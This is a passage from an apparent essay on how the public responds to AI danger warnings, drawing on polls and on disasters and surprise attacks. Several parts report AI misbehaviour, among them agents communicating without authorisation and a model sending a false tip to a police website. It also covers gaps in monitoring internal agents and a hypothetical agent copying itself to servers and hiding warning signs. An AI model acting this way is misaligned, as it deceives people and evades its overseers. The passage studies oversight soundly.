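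Sincerity rules out reporting bias but not knowledge bias, so Coxon may be entirely honest and still be wrong about what AI will do. His resignation also does not show that he saw something alarming that the company had hidden. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but that he worried the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners later.

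A single resignation is also weak evidence of what most researchers think. Among thousands of employees, the most worried are the most likely to leave, so a journalist who interviews only those who left will get a gloomier picture than the average, and one who interviews only those who stayed will get a rosier one. Hubinger's statement is useful because he publicly agreed with a critic of his employer and admitted a failing in the work he leads while still employed there, though he gave up less than Coxon by keeping his job. The Associated Press counted two current Anthropic employees, including Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon.

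The chief executives risked less by calling for a slowdown, because most of what they proposed depended on other companies or governments acting too. A company that doubts everyone else will slow down can safely promise to do so if they do. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists several reasons for doubt, including competition between the companies and with China, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from Trump.

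Some of their commitments required greater sacrifices of time, money or secrecy, although an outsider can't rule out commercial reasons for any of them. Amodei said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also put off its public share offering until at least the following year while it continued its safety work. In August, a month before the essay, it had said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

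The fact that developers keep building AI is weak evidence about whether they believe it is dangerous, although sceptics sometimes argue that people who really believed in the danger would stop. A developer might sincerely believe in it and carry on because they think a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead, but one who only wanted to win would give the same reason. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead.

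### What Americans believed

Pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in the weeks after Coxon resigned. Politico asked people to choose from several levels of risk (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were and whether they trusted company leaders (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked how fast people thought AI was developing (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A month after the warnings, ABC News reported another poll, conducted by ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

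| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September | Over 2,000 adults | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds said at least "moderate" |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | 1,277 adults, online | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% said they had not |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, online and by telephone | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% said too quick, 8% too slow |
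| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, same survey | Adults nationwide | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 45% none at all, 29% not so much |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults, online panel | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% said high |

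Question wording accounts for much of the gap between 73% and 33%. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, but would probably not call the risk high. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, warns that answers vary with the wording and the answer choices, although all five surveys he compared found more negative than positive views of AI. Landymore's headline uses the word "terrified", which is too strong for people who picked "moderate".

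The polls also don't show that the September warnings created this concern. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters, finished on 3 June, in which 27% already thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (May 2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. Neither question matches the later ones closely enough to measure a change.

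Answers to questions that pollsters had asked before changed only a little in September. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% of people thought AI was having a negative effect on society, the highest figure since they first asked in March, but only three points above August. Each poll had a margin of error of about three points, which makes the margin on the difference about four, so the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The larger change came earlier. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the March figure was 11 points higher than in April 2025. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figures for its results on human survival and trust in AI leaders.

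Public opinion about AI was also changing well before Coxon resigned. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021. According to Gallup (2026), 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The October poll by ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos did not repeat the September questions, so it can't show whether worry rose or fell as the news faded.

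Many people distrusted AI leaders but shared their concern. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders, so at least 47% must have held both views. In Politico's poll, only 26% thought the leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

These views are consistent if people judge a source's honesty separately from its willingness to protect them, as the PADM assumes. A voter can think an executive is telling the truth about a dangerous product and still expect him to keep selling it. Distrust might make the warning more frightening, because the person who controls the danger seems unlikely to reduce it.

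If so, the companies' low credibility may weaken their warnings that a threat exists less than their advice on what to do. Most Americans would accept a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. But they are suspicious of rules that the industry writes for itself, and in Quinnipiac's poll 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A government that adopted a company's proposals unchanged might lose much of this support.

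Concern about AI also does not make it a priority for most voters. In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, but only 6% of all those surveyed named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who expect AI to cause extinction have no means of escape comparable to leaving home before a hurricane floods it.

### When the company holds the evidence

A motive to mislead would matter less if outsiders could check the facts. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the Associated Press that people should judge success in AI as they do in aviation, where they don't tolerate crashes. Aviation also gathers evidence better. After an airliner crashes in the United States, federal investigators examine the flight recorders, and the airline can't choose which parts they hear.

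AI developers hold most of the equivalent records. Csernatoni (2026) argues in *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* that outsiders can investigate an incident only as far as the company chooses to share its data, and that companies largely define the risks and the terms on which others examine them. The public faced a similar problem at Three Mile Island, where the utility that ran the reactor was also a main source of information about it.

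Two cases from 2026 show how long the public can wait for a warning. A Medicare breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, October 2026). The tip did little harm because the site marked it as spam.

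A delay of a few months can make evidence out of date. At the rate METR measured, AI models' time horizons grow by nearly 80% in three months. By the time Australian officials could ask what had gone wrong in June, developers might have been using considerably more capable agents.

Companies sometimes delay warnings because they don't know what has happened or misunderstand the evidence they have, not because they want to hide something. Csernatoni describes how OpenAI staff could see from May that the company's agents were communicating without authorisation, but didn't grasp how much this mattered until a cybersecurity alert in July prompted a wider investigation. Even an honest company could not have given the public a useful warning in June, because nobody there understood what the agents were doing.

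Evidence about Anthropic's growing use of AI in its own research raises a harder problem, because the company gave a safety reason for withholding it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

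That could well be true. Instructions for making AI improve faster would be dangerous in the hands of a careless rival, for the same reason that the acceleration itself is worrying. But the redactions would also protect a commercial secret. Readers can't tell how much each reason contributed, so they have to rely on METR, which saw the evidence and stood by its conclusion.

METR contradicted Anthropic in a separate review that month, saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. If the company's warnings were marketing, we would expect it to have exaggerated how fast its models were improving. The understatement may have been an honest mistake, but it shows why officials should not assume that companies always overstate the danger.

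Anthropic made its next statement to investors, in an amended filing for its share offering on 10 November. It said that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy, "based on what we expect from future models". Companies can face lawsuits if such a filing misleads investors about something important, so exaggerating there is riskier than in an essay or a post. This makes filings a useful source for officials who want to know what a developer believes about its own technology.

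### Evaluators inside the company

The employee-like access that Amodei promised includes an office, a badge and a company laptop, so that evaluators can watch safety practices day to day. By mid-October Anthropic had given this access to six METR staff, whom it compared to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

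OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but each works within a scope agreed with the company. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Earlier work at OpenAI suggests that this kind of access is worth having, because it uncovered a gap that no outsider could have found by testing the finished product. For three weeks, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. As METR described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), they found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards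 for success. OpenAI has since started monitoring all such runs for its most capable models.

METR has less power than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices and penalise it if it refuses. METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts on them. It also depends on the company's cooperation, since a developer that voluntarily lets evaluators in can later ask them to leave. An evaluator who wants to keep access may therefore soften a criticism without being asked.

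Payment can distort judgment further. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which by law had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then cut their pollution.

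Governments are now also asking AI companies to hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire one by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know exactly what to check. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The experience in Gujarat suggests that whether developers choose and pay their own auditors matters a great deal.

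In Verasight's survey, 89% of Americans wanted independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release. When asked whether they would trust the US government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion, so many people have not decided which source to believe.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

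California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, starting in January 2027, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). That is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of being caught may deter companies more than the fine.

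A deadline can speed up reporting only after a company has discovered an incident. California's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers the incident. If Anthropic took most of two months to find the false tip, a 72-hour limit would have saved the Philadelphia police very little time. Faster detection requires better monitoring, which inside evaluators can test.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's definition covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The false tip, which hurt nobody, probably falls outside this definition, and the Medicare breach may too. Yet disaster planners need reports of minor incidents most, because only these happen often enough to reveal a pattern before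 something serious happens.

Finally, a report may not reach the people who need it. California's law was already in force in June, but it directs developers to notify the state's emergency services office, not the victims. A foreign health ministry with an intruder in its systems still has to wait for the company to notify it, unless a state office passes the report on or the ministry's own country has a similar law.

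## Evidence from radiation and chemical accidents

People who lived near the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania also depended on a company to tell them what had gone wrong. During the accident there in March 1979, they couldn't see or smell the danger, had no earlier accident at the plant to compare it with, and heard officials contradict one another. Far more people left than officials had advised to go, which suggests that people don't always ignore warnings when they lack sensory cues, past experience and consistent official advice.

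### Five days in Pennsylvania

At about 4 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. Part of the core melted, but people in the towns across the river could not see any of this happening.

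Many people first heard about the accident on the radio. A Harrisburg station reported it at 8.25 a.m., after its traffic reporter heard talk of police and fire crews mobilising. Late that morning the lieutenant governor, William Scranton, said everything was under control and the public was in no danger. By the end of the afternoon he said the situation was more complex than the company, Metropolitan Edison, had first led the state to believe.

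Thursday was calmer, and an official from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told reporters that the danger was over for people outside the plant.

On Friday morning the plant released a burst of radioactive gas, and a helicopter crew above the plant measured 1,200 millirem an hour. NRC staff near Washington had just calculated that a leak from the plant's gas tanks could produce the same dose rate at ground level. They took the match as confirmation, although the crew had taken its reading directly over the vent, where the gas was most concentrated. They recommended evacuating people within ten miles, and a county emergency director told radio listeners that an evacuation might be coming. About an hour later the NRC's chairman told the governor, Dick Thornburgh, that no evacuation was necessary.

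Thornburgh urged everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. Shortly after noon, he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and he closed the schools in that area. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Three-Mile Island Syndrome* includes a recording of this second announcement, in which he said the advice applied "until further notice". Within hours, residents had heard that they might have to evacuate, that they should stay indoors, and that some of them should leave.

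By the evening they were also hearing about a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor, and on Saturday news reports said it might explode. Harold Denton, the NRC official whom President Carter had sent to the plant, said there was no immediate danger. Carter toured the plant on Sunday, and engineers worked out that the reactor held too little oxygen for the bubble to explode. Thornburgh didn't lift his advice until 9 April.

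The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the public's right to information had been badly served, but found no systematic attempt at a cover-up. It blamed the sources, how they passed information to the press, and the press's own reporting. Residents still had good reason to doubt the company running the plant, which had the most expertise but had already given the state misleading information.

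### Why so many people left

Thornburgh's advice to leave applied to a few thousand people, but in *The Social and Economic Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1980), Flynn and Chalmers reported that more than a third of the roughly 370,000 people within fifteen miles left. About 60% of those within five miles left, as did about 32% of those between ten and fifteen miles away, where nobody had advised people to leave or stay indoors.

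These figures come from a telephone survey of about 1,500 households that the NRC commissioned in July and August 1979. It covered 450 households within five miles of the plant, 350 between five and ten miles away, 200 between ten and fifteen, and the rest up to 55 miles away. Of the households that left, about nine in ten said that the situation had seemed dangerous, about eight in ten that the information was confusing, and about three-quarters that they wanted to avoid the danger or confusion of a forced evacuation. Many of those who stayed said they were waiting for an order to leave, saw no danger or couldn't leave their jobs.

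The second of these reasons counts against the idea that confusion makes people wait. In the PADM, people with unclear information keep looking for better information until time runs out. Many people in Pennsylvania left because they no longer expected to get better information. They could also keep looking after they left, for example from a relative's house about 100 miles away, the typical distance evacuees travelled.

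The invisibility of radiation probably increased the number of people who evacuated. A visible cue may reassure people as well as alarm them. Someone living beside a flooding river, for example, can see that the water is still well below the house. In 1979, a family seven miles from Three Mile Island knew that the governor considered five miles too close for a pregnant woman, but could not check that the danger stopped there. Their only reassurance came from officials who had already changed their minds.

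People near Three Mile Island had no environmental cues, but they had plenty of social cues, which are also closely tied to evacuation in hurricanes. They could see neighbours packing and parents collecting children from school. The accident therefore shows how people behave without environmental cues, but not how they behave without social cues as well.

Leaving the area around Three Mile Island was a reasonable precaution, although researchers often describe the evacuation as an over-response because the average dose to people nearby was only about 1 millirem, roughly a sixth of a chest X-ray. On Friday nobody could promise that the reactor would stay under control, and engineers discovered years later that about half of the core had melted. A long weekend away also caused little disruption for a family with a car and a relative to stay with.

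### The comparison with a volcano and three floods

Ronald Perry, later a co-author of the PADM, examined whether people near Three Mile Island decided to evacuate differently from people facing natural disasters. *Citizen Evacuation in Response to Nuclear and Nonnuclear Threats* (1981) compares the Three Mile Island residents with people who faced the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens and people in three floods. Perry looked at how they first learned of the threat, which sources they trusted, and why they left or stayed.

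Mount St. Helens is a useful comparison because it was also unfamiliar, but its warning signs were visible for weeks. The volcano had last erupted in 1857, so nobody living nearby had experienced an eruption. Steam and ash began bursting from the summit in late March 1980, and one side swelled outwards. Even so, owners of cabins inside the closed area demanded to be let back in. On 17 May officials escorted a convoy of them to collect their belongings. A second convoy was planned for ten o'clock the next morning, but the mountain erupted at 8.32 and killed 57 people. Harry Truman, who ran a lodge below the volcano and had refused to leave, was among the dead.

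Perry's research on evacuation emphasises four conditions under which people leave: they believe the threat is real, they expect it to affect them personally, they have a workable plan for getting away, and their household is together or accounted for. The cabin owners could see that the volcano was active, but many evidently did not expect it to harm them during a short visit. In Pennsylvania, it was unusually easy for families to plan their departure and gather their households. Most had a car and somewhere to go, and schools closed on a Friday, which brought parents and children together just before a weekend.

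He concluded that the same variables explain how people respond to nuclear and natural threats, after allowing for people's dread of radiation. This suggests that a new hazard changes how strongly people react but not how they decide, which is encouraging for applying disaster research to AI.

His evidence for it is limited. He relied on surveys that other researchers had designed for other purposes, so he could compare answers only where the questions were similar. He describes his sources as probability samples, in which every household has a known chance of being chosen. But the NRC called its survey a "randomized quota sample", in which interviewers fill a set number of places for each area. If interviewers replaced people who didn't answer, the survey may have missed families who were still away or had moved. Interviewers also asked people in July and August, when they knew how the accident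 had ended, to explain a decision they had made in March.

A larger problem is that he had only one nuclear accident. Unlike the residents in the floods, those at Three Mile Island dreaded radiation, but they also had no visible sign of danger, depended on a company for information and heard officials contradict themselves. Any of these differences could have made more people leave. If researchers attribute the gap to dread, they are assigning to dread whatever the other variables leave unexplained, and no result from a single accident could prove them wrong.

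The fit between Perry's findings and the PADM does not independently confirm the model either, because a model partly based on Three Mile Island should be able to describe what happened there. *Returning Home after Decontamination?*, a study of how people would respond after a nuclear accident, reports that researchers first applied the PADM to nuclear accidents.

### Radiation without the dread

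Radon can help separate the effects of dread and invisibility because people can't sense it but have little fear of it. It is a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, and the US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year. Each year an average American receives roughly 200 times as much radiation from radon as an average resident near Three Mile Island received from the accident. Yet many households have never bought an inexpensive kit to measure the radon in their homes.

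Invisibility therefore doesn't by itself make people over-respond. Radon exposure has no clear moment of onset, no company to blame, and no governor giving warnings on the radio. Radon also does its damage over decades, so one more month without a test seems to matter little. Residents near Three Mile Island, by contrast, were responding to a dramatic public event involving radiation, which they had already learned to fear from films and decades of worry about nuclear war. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas twelve days before the accident.

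*The Radiological Accident in Goiânia* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 1988) describes an accident in Brazil that killed four people. In September 1987, two men looking for scrap metal took a capsule of radioactive caesium from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic. The owner of a scrapyard noticed that the powder inside glowed blue and showed it to his family and neighbours, some of whom took pieces home or rubbed it on their skin. Nobody recognised the danger for about two weeks. Then the owner's wife, who suspected that the powder was making people ill, took it to a clinic by bus.

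Before the source was identified, its one visible sign attracted people to it. After the news broke that it was radioactive, about 112,000 people went through radiation checks, many at the city's football stadium, including people with no symptoms and no known contact with the powder. Only 249, or about one in 450, were contaminated.

The pattern may be relevant to AI, which most people know as a useful product. They might take little notice of a danger until someone names it, and then even people far from the places it affects might react to the name. However, people in Goiânia already associated "radiation" with something terrible. The September 2026 polls show widespread worry about AI, but it is much less clear what people picture when they worry or what they would do about it.

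### A chemical town and a cartoon turtle

In some places, knowing what to do about a hazard matters more than dreading it. Heath, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness*, tested the PADM in an American community surrounded by petrochemical plants. They surveyed 400 residents by telephone in each of four years (1995, 1998, 2002 and 2012). They asked about sheltering in place, which means going indoors and sealing the building against outside air until a toxic cloud has passed.

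Residents' views of protective actions and of stakeholder norms (what the people and organisations involved ought to do) predicted whether they intended to shelter, but perceived threat did not. In a sample of 400, even a correlation of about .1 would normally be statistically significant, so any separate effect of perceived threat on intentions was probably small.

Residents' opinions of Wally Wise Guy were a better guide to their intentions. Wally is a cartoon turtle who teaches people to go indoors during a chemical release, as a turtle withdraws into its shell. Residents' opinions of him correlated with their views of protective actions and stakeholder norms, and their views of his advice predicted whether they intended to shelter. Heath and colleagues attribute this to response efficacy, the belief that an action will work.

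We can't conclude that a turtle would persuade people anywhere. Residents who already planned to shelter may have paid more attention to the turtle. The surveys also measured what people said they would do, and studies of hypothetical hurricanes show how much that can differ from what people do in a real one. Perceived threat might have mattered little because most people in a town full of chemical plants accept that a release could happen, or because going indoors takes so little effort that they would do it even for a small risk.

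*An Empirical Study on Hazardous Chemicals Risk of Urban Residents in China* (Wang, Liu and Liu, 2021) found a larger role for threat. The study collected 1,700 questionnaires in five places with major chemical factories, including Tianjin and Lanzhou, and found that perceived threat was a significant intermediate step in residents' decisions about how to respond. Wang and colleagues say that city residents there don't understand hazardous chemicals well. People who have spent years learning one simple response may not need to think much about the danger before using it, while people without such training first have to work out how serious it is. Neither study tested this explanation for the difference directly, and they also differ in country, questions and statistical method.

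If this is right, it suggests a way to prepare for hazards that people can't sense. The petrochemical community agreed on one action in advance and taught it for years, so a resident who hears the siren can go indoors without first finding out what has leaked or how toxic it is.

Many chemicals do provide a cue, because they smell. In the survey experiment *Protective Behaviour of Citizens to Transport Accidents Involving Hazardous Materials*, 881 people chose how they would respond to a series of imaginary accidents. Weak smells made them no more likely to seek shelter than no smell. Judging by the statistical model, a strong smell of ammonia roughly tripled the odds that they would shelter, and a strong smell of mercaptan, the rotten-smelling compound added to natural gas, raised the odds by about 80%. But people much preferred to escape, and almost any smell made them more likely to choose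 that.

During a short chemical release, people are often safer indoors. The smell of gas can convince them that the threat is real but also prompt them to run outside, where they may pass through the gas. Safety campaigns that use a turtle mascot to teach sheltering indoors can correct that response, although they can't alert people to a leak.

### After the fire in East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, an Ohio village near the Pennsylvania border. Truthout's *Ohio Train Derailment Reveals Danger of Plastics Boom and Corporate Cost-Cutting* (2023) reports that the fire burned for days and covered the village in smoke. People nearby could tell that something was wrong without instruments, and officials evacuated hundreds of people.

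Three days after the derailment, officials released and burned vinyl chloride from five tank cars because they feared an explosion. The National Transportation Safety Board later concluded that this had been unnecessary. The railway, Norfolk Southern, and its contractors had told the officials that a dangerous reaction might be under way in the tanks, but had not passed on the chemical manufacturer's view that it wasn't. Like Scranton in 1979, the officials had to rely on a company that controlled much of the evidence, but this time the incomplete information made the danger seem greater than it was.

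When residents went home, the problem was much harder to see. Chemicals might have settled on their furniture or entered their wells, and they had to decide whether to have their homes tested, clean them or stay away. Toland, Whelton and colleagues studied these decisions in *What drives household protective actions in an industrial crisis?*, using a survey of 259 people in Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia.

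Environmental cues had limited influence. Social cues, such as engagement in the community, had a significant influence, as did whether people thought the response was fair and transparent. Toland and colleagues say these households acted without official warnings or recommendations about contamination in their homes, but *Risk perceptions, government role, and public protective behavior* reports that authorities encouraged frequent indoor cleaning and air quality monitoring. Both can be true if the advice was too general for a family to judge whether its own house was safe.

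Officials couldn't give better advice until they knew which chemicals were present and where. Toland and colleagues argue that gaps in sampling and testing may have kept officials from detecting some hazards, further weakening an already underdeveloped warning system. After a chemical spill, officials have to identify the hazard during the emergency, whereas hurricane forecasters know what kind of hazard is coming even when its track is uncertain.

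The finding about cues applies only to this later stage. Smoke and flames may well have persuaded people to evacuate on the first night. A smell that lingers for weeks is much less useful, because residents can't judge from it whether the amount of chemical left in the house is harmful. With 259 people, the survey could also have missed a modest effect.

Fairness may have mattered because residents had little else to judge by. Even residents who couldn't interpret a test result could see who had commissioned the test, whether their street had been left out and whether officials answered questions. An AI developer's customers are in a similar position when they read an evaluation of its latest model.

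### A place, an end and a way out

These accidents have much in common with AI hazards, but each also gave people three things that an AI warning may not.

Officials explained the danger at Three Mile Island badly, but people knew where the reactor was and could make themselves safer by driving away from it. Much of the apparent over-response came from people adding a margin to the five-mile radius in the governor's evacuation advice. If an AI agent had copied itself to servers in several countries, neither families nor governments could measure their distance from the danger. A warning that specified no area might lead people everywhere to take precautions, or it might give them no reason to think that they in particular should act.

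The emergencies also ended. Thornburgh lifted his advice after ten days, and a cloud of gas usually disperses within hours. People will put up with sheltering indoors or staying with relatives when they expect to return to normal soon. A bank that disconnected its AI systems because of a general warning would have no end date to plan for, and its costs would grow every week. The slow contamination in East Palestine is a closer parallel, and people there were still unsure what to do long after the fire was out.

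Finally, people had an obvious action they could take without anyone's permission. A family could drive away or shut its windows whatever the neighbours, the company or the governor decided. Most people have no equivalent protection against a loss of control of AI. The organisations that could restrict an AI system's permissions or keep it out of a power grid would often need the cooperation of suppliers and regulators, and might lose business to competitors that did nothing.

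It is risky to expect an AI warning to produce a rush to safety like the one after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The people who left home then were frightened and confused, but they could act on their fear because they had cars and relatives to stay with elsewhere.

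## When the hazard can react to the warning

An adaptive hazard is a source of danger that can change its behaviour in response to detection or warning. The best-studied example is an enemy preparing a surprise attack. A hurricane, by contrast, follows the same track whether or not a town evacuates, so forecasters can publish everything they know without changing the storm. Similarly, the families who drove away from Three Mile Island had no effect on the reactor.

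An enemy can hide the signs of an attack or set off false alarms until people stop responding. It can also call off the attack once the other side has prepared, which makes whoever gave the warning look wrong. Historians have examples of all three from the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars, although they disagree about how much the enemy caused each warning failure.

### Radio silence before Pearl Harbor

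In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to Japan's attack in December 1941, from noise, the evidence that pointed elsewhere. American agencies held many of the signals, but some got lost among reports suggesting that Japan would advance southwards or into Siberia. The bureaucracy passed others on slowly, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed them.

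Japanese forces added to the confusion by changing their radio call signs about a week before the attack (Copple, 2024, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*). The fleet then sailed in radio silence while stations on land sent false messages for the Americans to intercept. Layton, a naval intelligence officer, later said he had assumed that Japan's aircraft carriers were still in home waters, because carriers at sea normally produced a different pattern of radio traffic.

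That conclusion would have been sensible if the ships' crews hadn't cared who was listening. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models how an analyst starts with a probability for each scenario and revises it as signals arrive. The same method can show how much hiding a signal distorts those probabilities.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance of an attack and watches for a sign that appears in 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such situations, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The sign is absent in 10 of the dangerous ones and 855 of the safe ones. If the analyst does not see the sign, the risk is therefore 10 in 865, or about 1.2%.

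Now suppose the enemy hides the sign so well that it appears in only 10% of dangerous cases, the same as in safe ones. The analyst will see no sign in 45 dangerous situations and 855 safe ones, so the risk when no sign appears is 45 in 900, which is still 5%. But an analyst who doesn't know about the concealment will calculate a risk of 1.2%.

A government that considers a precaution worth paying for when the risk is above 2% would wrongly reject it. An analyst who suspects concealment can allow for it without being sure. If there is an even chance that the enemy is hiding the sign, seeing nothing should lower the estimate only from 5% to about 3.1%, so the government should still pay for the precaution.

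Some signs are hard to hide because an attack can't go ahead without them. Russia set up field hospitals near the Ukrainian border days before it invaded in February 2022. An AI agent that copied itself to new servers would need computing power that somebody pays for, so an unexplained bill might be better evidence than the agent's own account of its work.

### Exercises beside the Suez Canal

Egypt couldn't hide an army gathering beside the Suez Canal, so it gave Israel an innocent explanation. Copple reports that Egypt began holding yearly exercises there in the late 1960s so that Israeli analysts would expect a surge of troops and stop reacting to it. In September 1973 Egypt announced another exercise, to run from 1 to 7 October. It called up reservists, then said publicly that it had released 20,000 of them. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, Yom Kippur.

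An enemy that holds repeated exercises leaves the sign in plain view but makes it common in peacetime. The table shows how this affects the analyst's estimate, starting from a 5% risk in each row. In the last row, the exercises have raised the share of safe cases that show the sign from 10% to 60%.

| What the enemy does | Sign appears in dangerous cases | Sign appears in safe cases | Risk if the analyst sees the sign | Risk if the analyst doesn't |
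|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't interfere | 80% | 10% | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| Hides the sign | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Provokes false alarms | 80% | 60% | 6.6% | 2.6% |

Troops by the canal would have been alarming in the first year. After several years of exercises, their presence was only weak evidence of an attack, and an analyst who discounted it was reasoning correctly from the record. In tornado research, false alarms do not consistently weaken the response to later warnings, but nobody produces those false alarms on purpose.

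False alarms also burdened Israel more than Egypt. Egypt's soldiers got useful training from each exercise, while Israel relied on reservists and had to take tens of thousands of people away from their jobs to respond in earnest. In such a contest, the side that provokes the alarms can usually keep going longer.

Copple's account may give Egypt's planners too much credit, since much of Israel's error came from its own assumptions. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel, and it watched Egyptian airfields for signs of preparation for a sweeping bombing campaign. Egypt had decided that it would lose too many aircraft in such a campaign, so it planned a ground assault across the canal, which didn't require the preparations Israel was watching for.

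According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir*, an Israeli army investigation found that Egypt and Syria knew Israel put great weight on how much they feared it. They took advantage of this by deliberately giving Israel plenty of false information about their fears.

### What happened in May 1973

Evacuating a town doesn't stop a hurricane, so people who return to wrecked houses can see that the forecasters were right, but preparing for an attack may prevent it. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, quotes the historian Avi Shlaim on the resulting paradox: if analysts predict a war and the attacker cancels it because it has lost the element of surprise, the analysts' success makes their prediction false and discredits them.

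The usual example comes from five months before the Yom Kippur War. *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) gives the familiar version. Reports reached Israel that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Defence minister Moshe Dayan and army chief of staff David Elazar prepared for war, and the preparations are usually said to have included a costly call-up of reservists. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought the Arabs knew they weren't ready to fight. No attack came, and insiders praised Zeira for staying calm.

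Betts reports that Elazar lost credibility over this and complained that he could no longer argue effectively with intelligence officers. Israeli commanders thought war was more likely in May than they did in October, when it began.

But a quiet May was poor evidence against him. Suppose his colleagues had thought there was a 50% chance that Egypt was planning to attack, and a 90% chance that Israel's preparations would make Egypt cancel such a plan. A quiet May would then have been 90% likely if he was right about the plan and certain if he was wrong, so it should have lowered their confidence in him only from 50% to 47%.

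The preparations may not have deterred anyone. On the familiar account, the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, intended to attack in May but postponed because his Syrian ally wanted time to absorb new Soviet weapons. If so, Elazar was right about the plan and Zeira was right about the outcome, though for the wrong reasons, and Israel's mobilisation made no difference.

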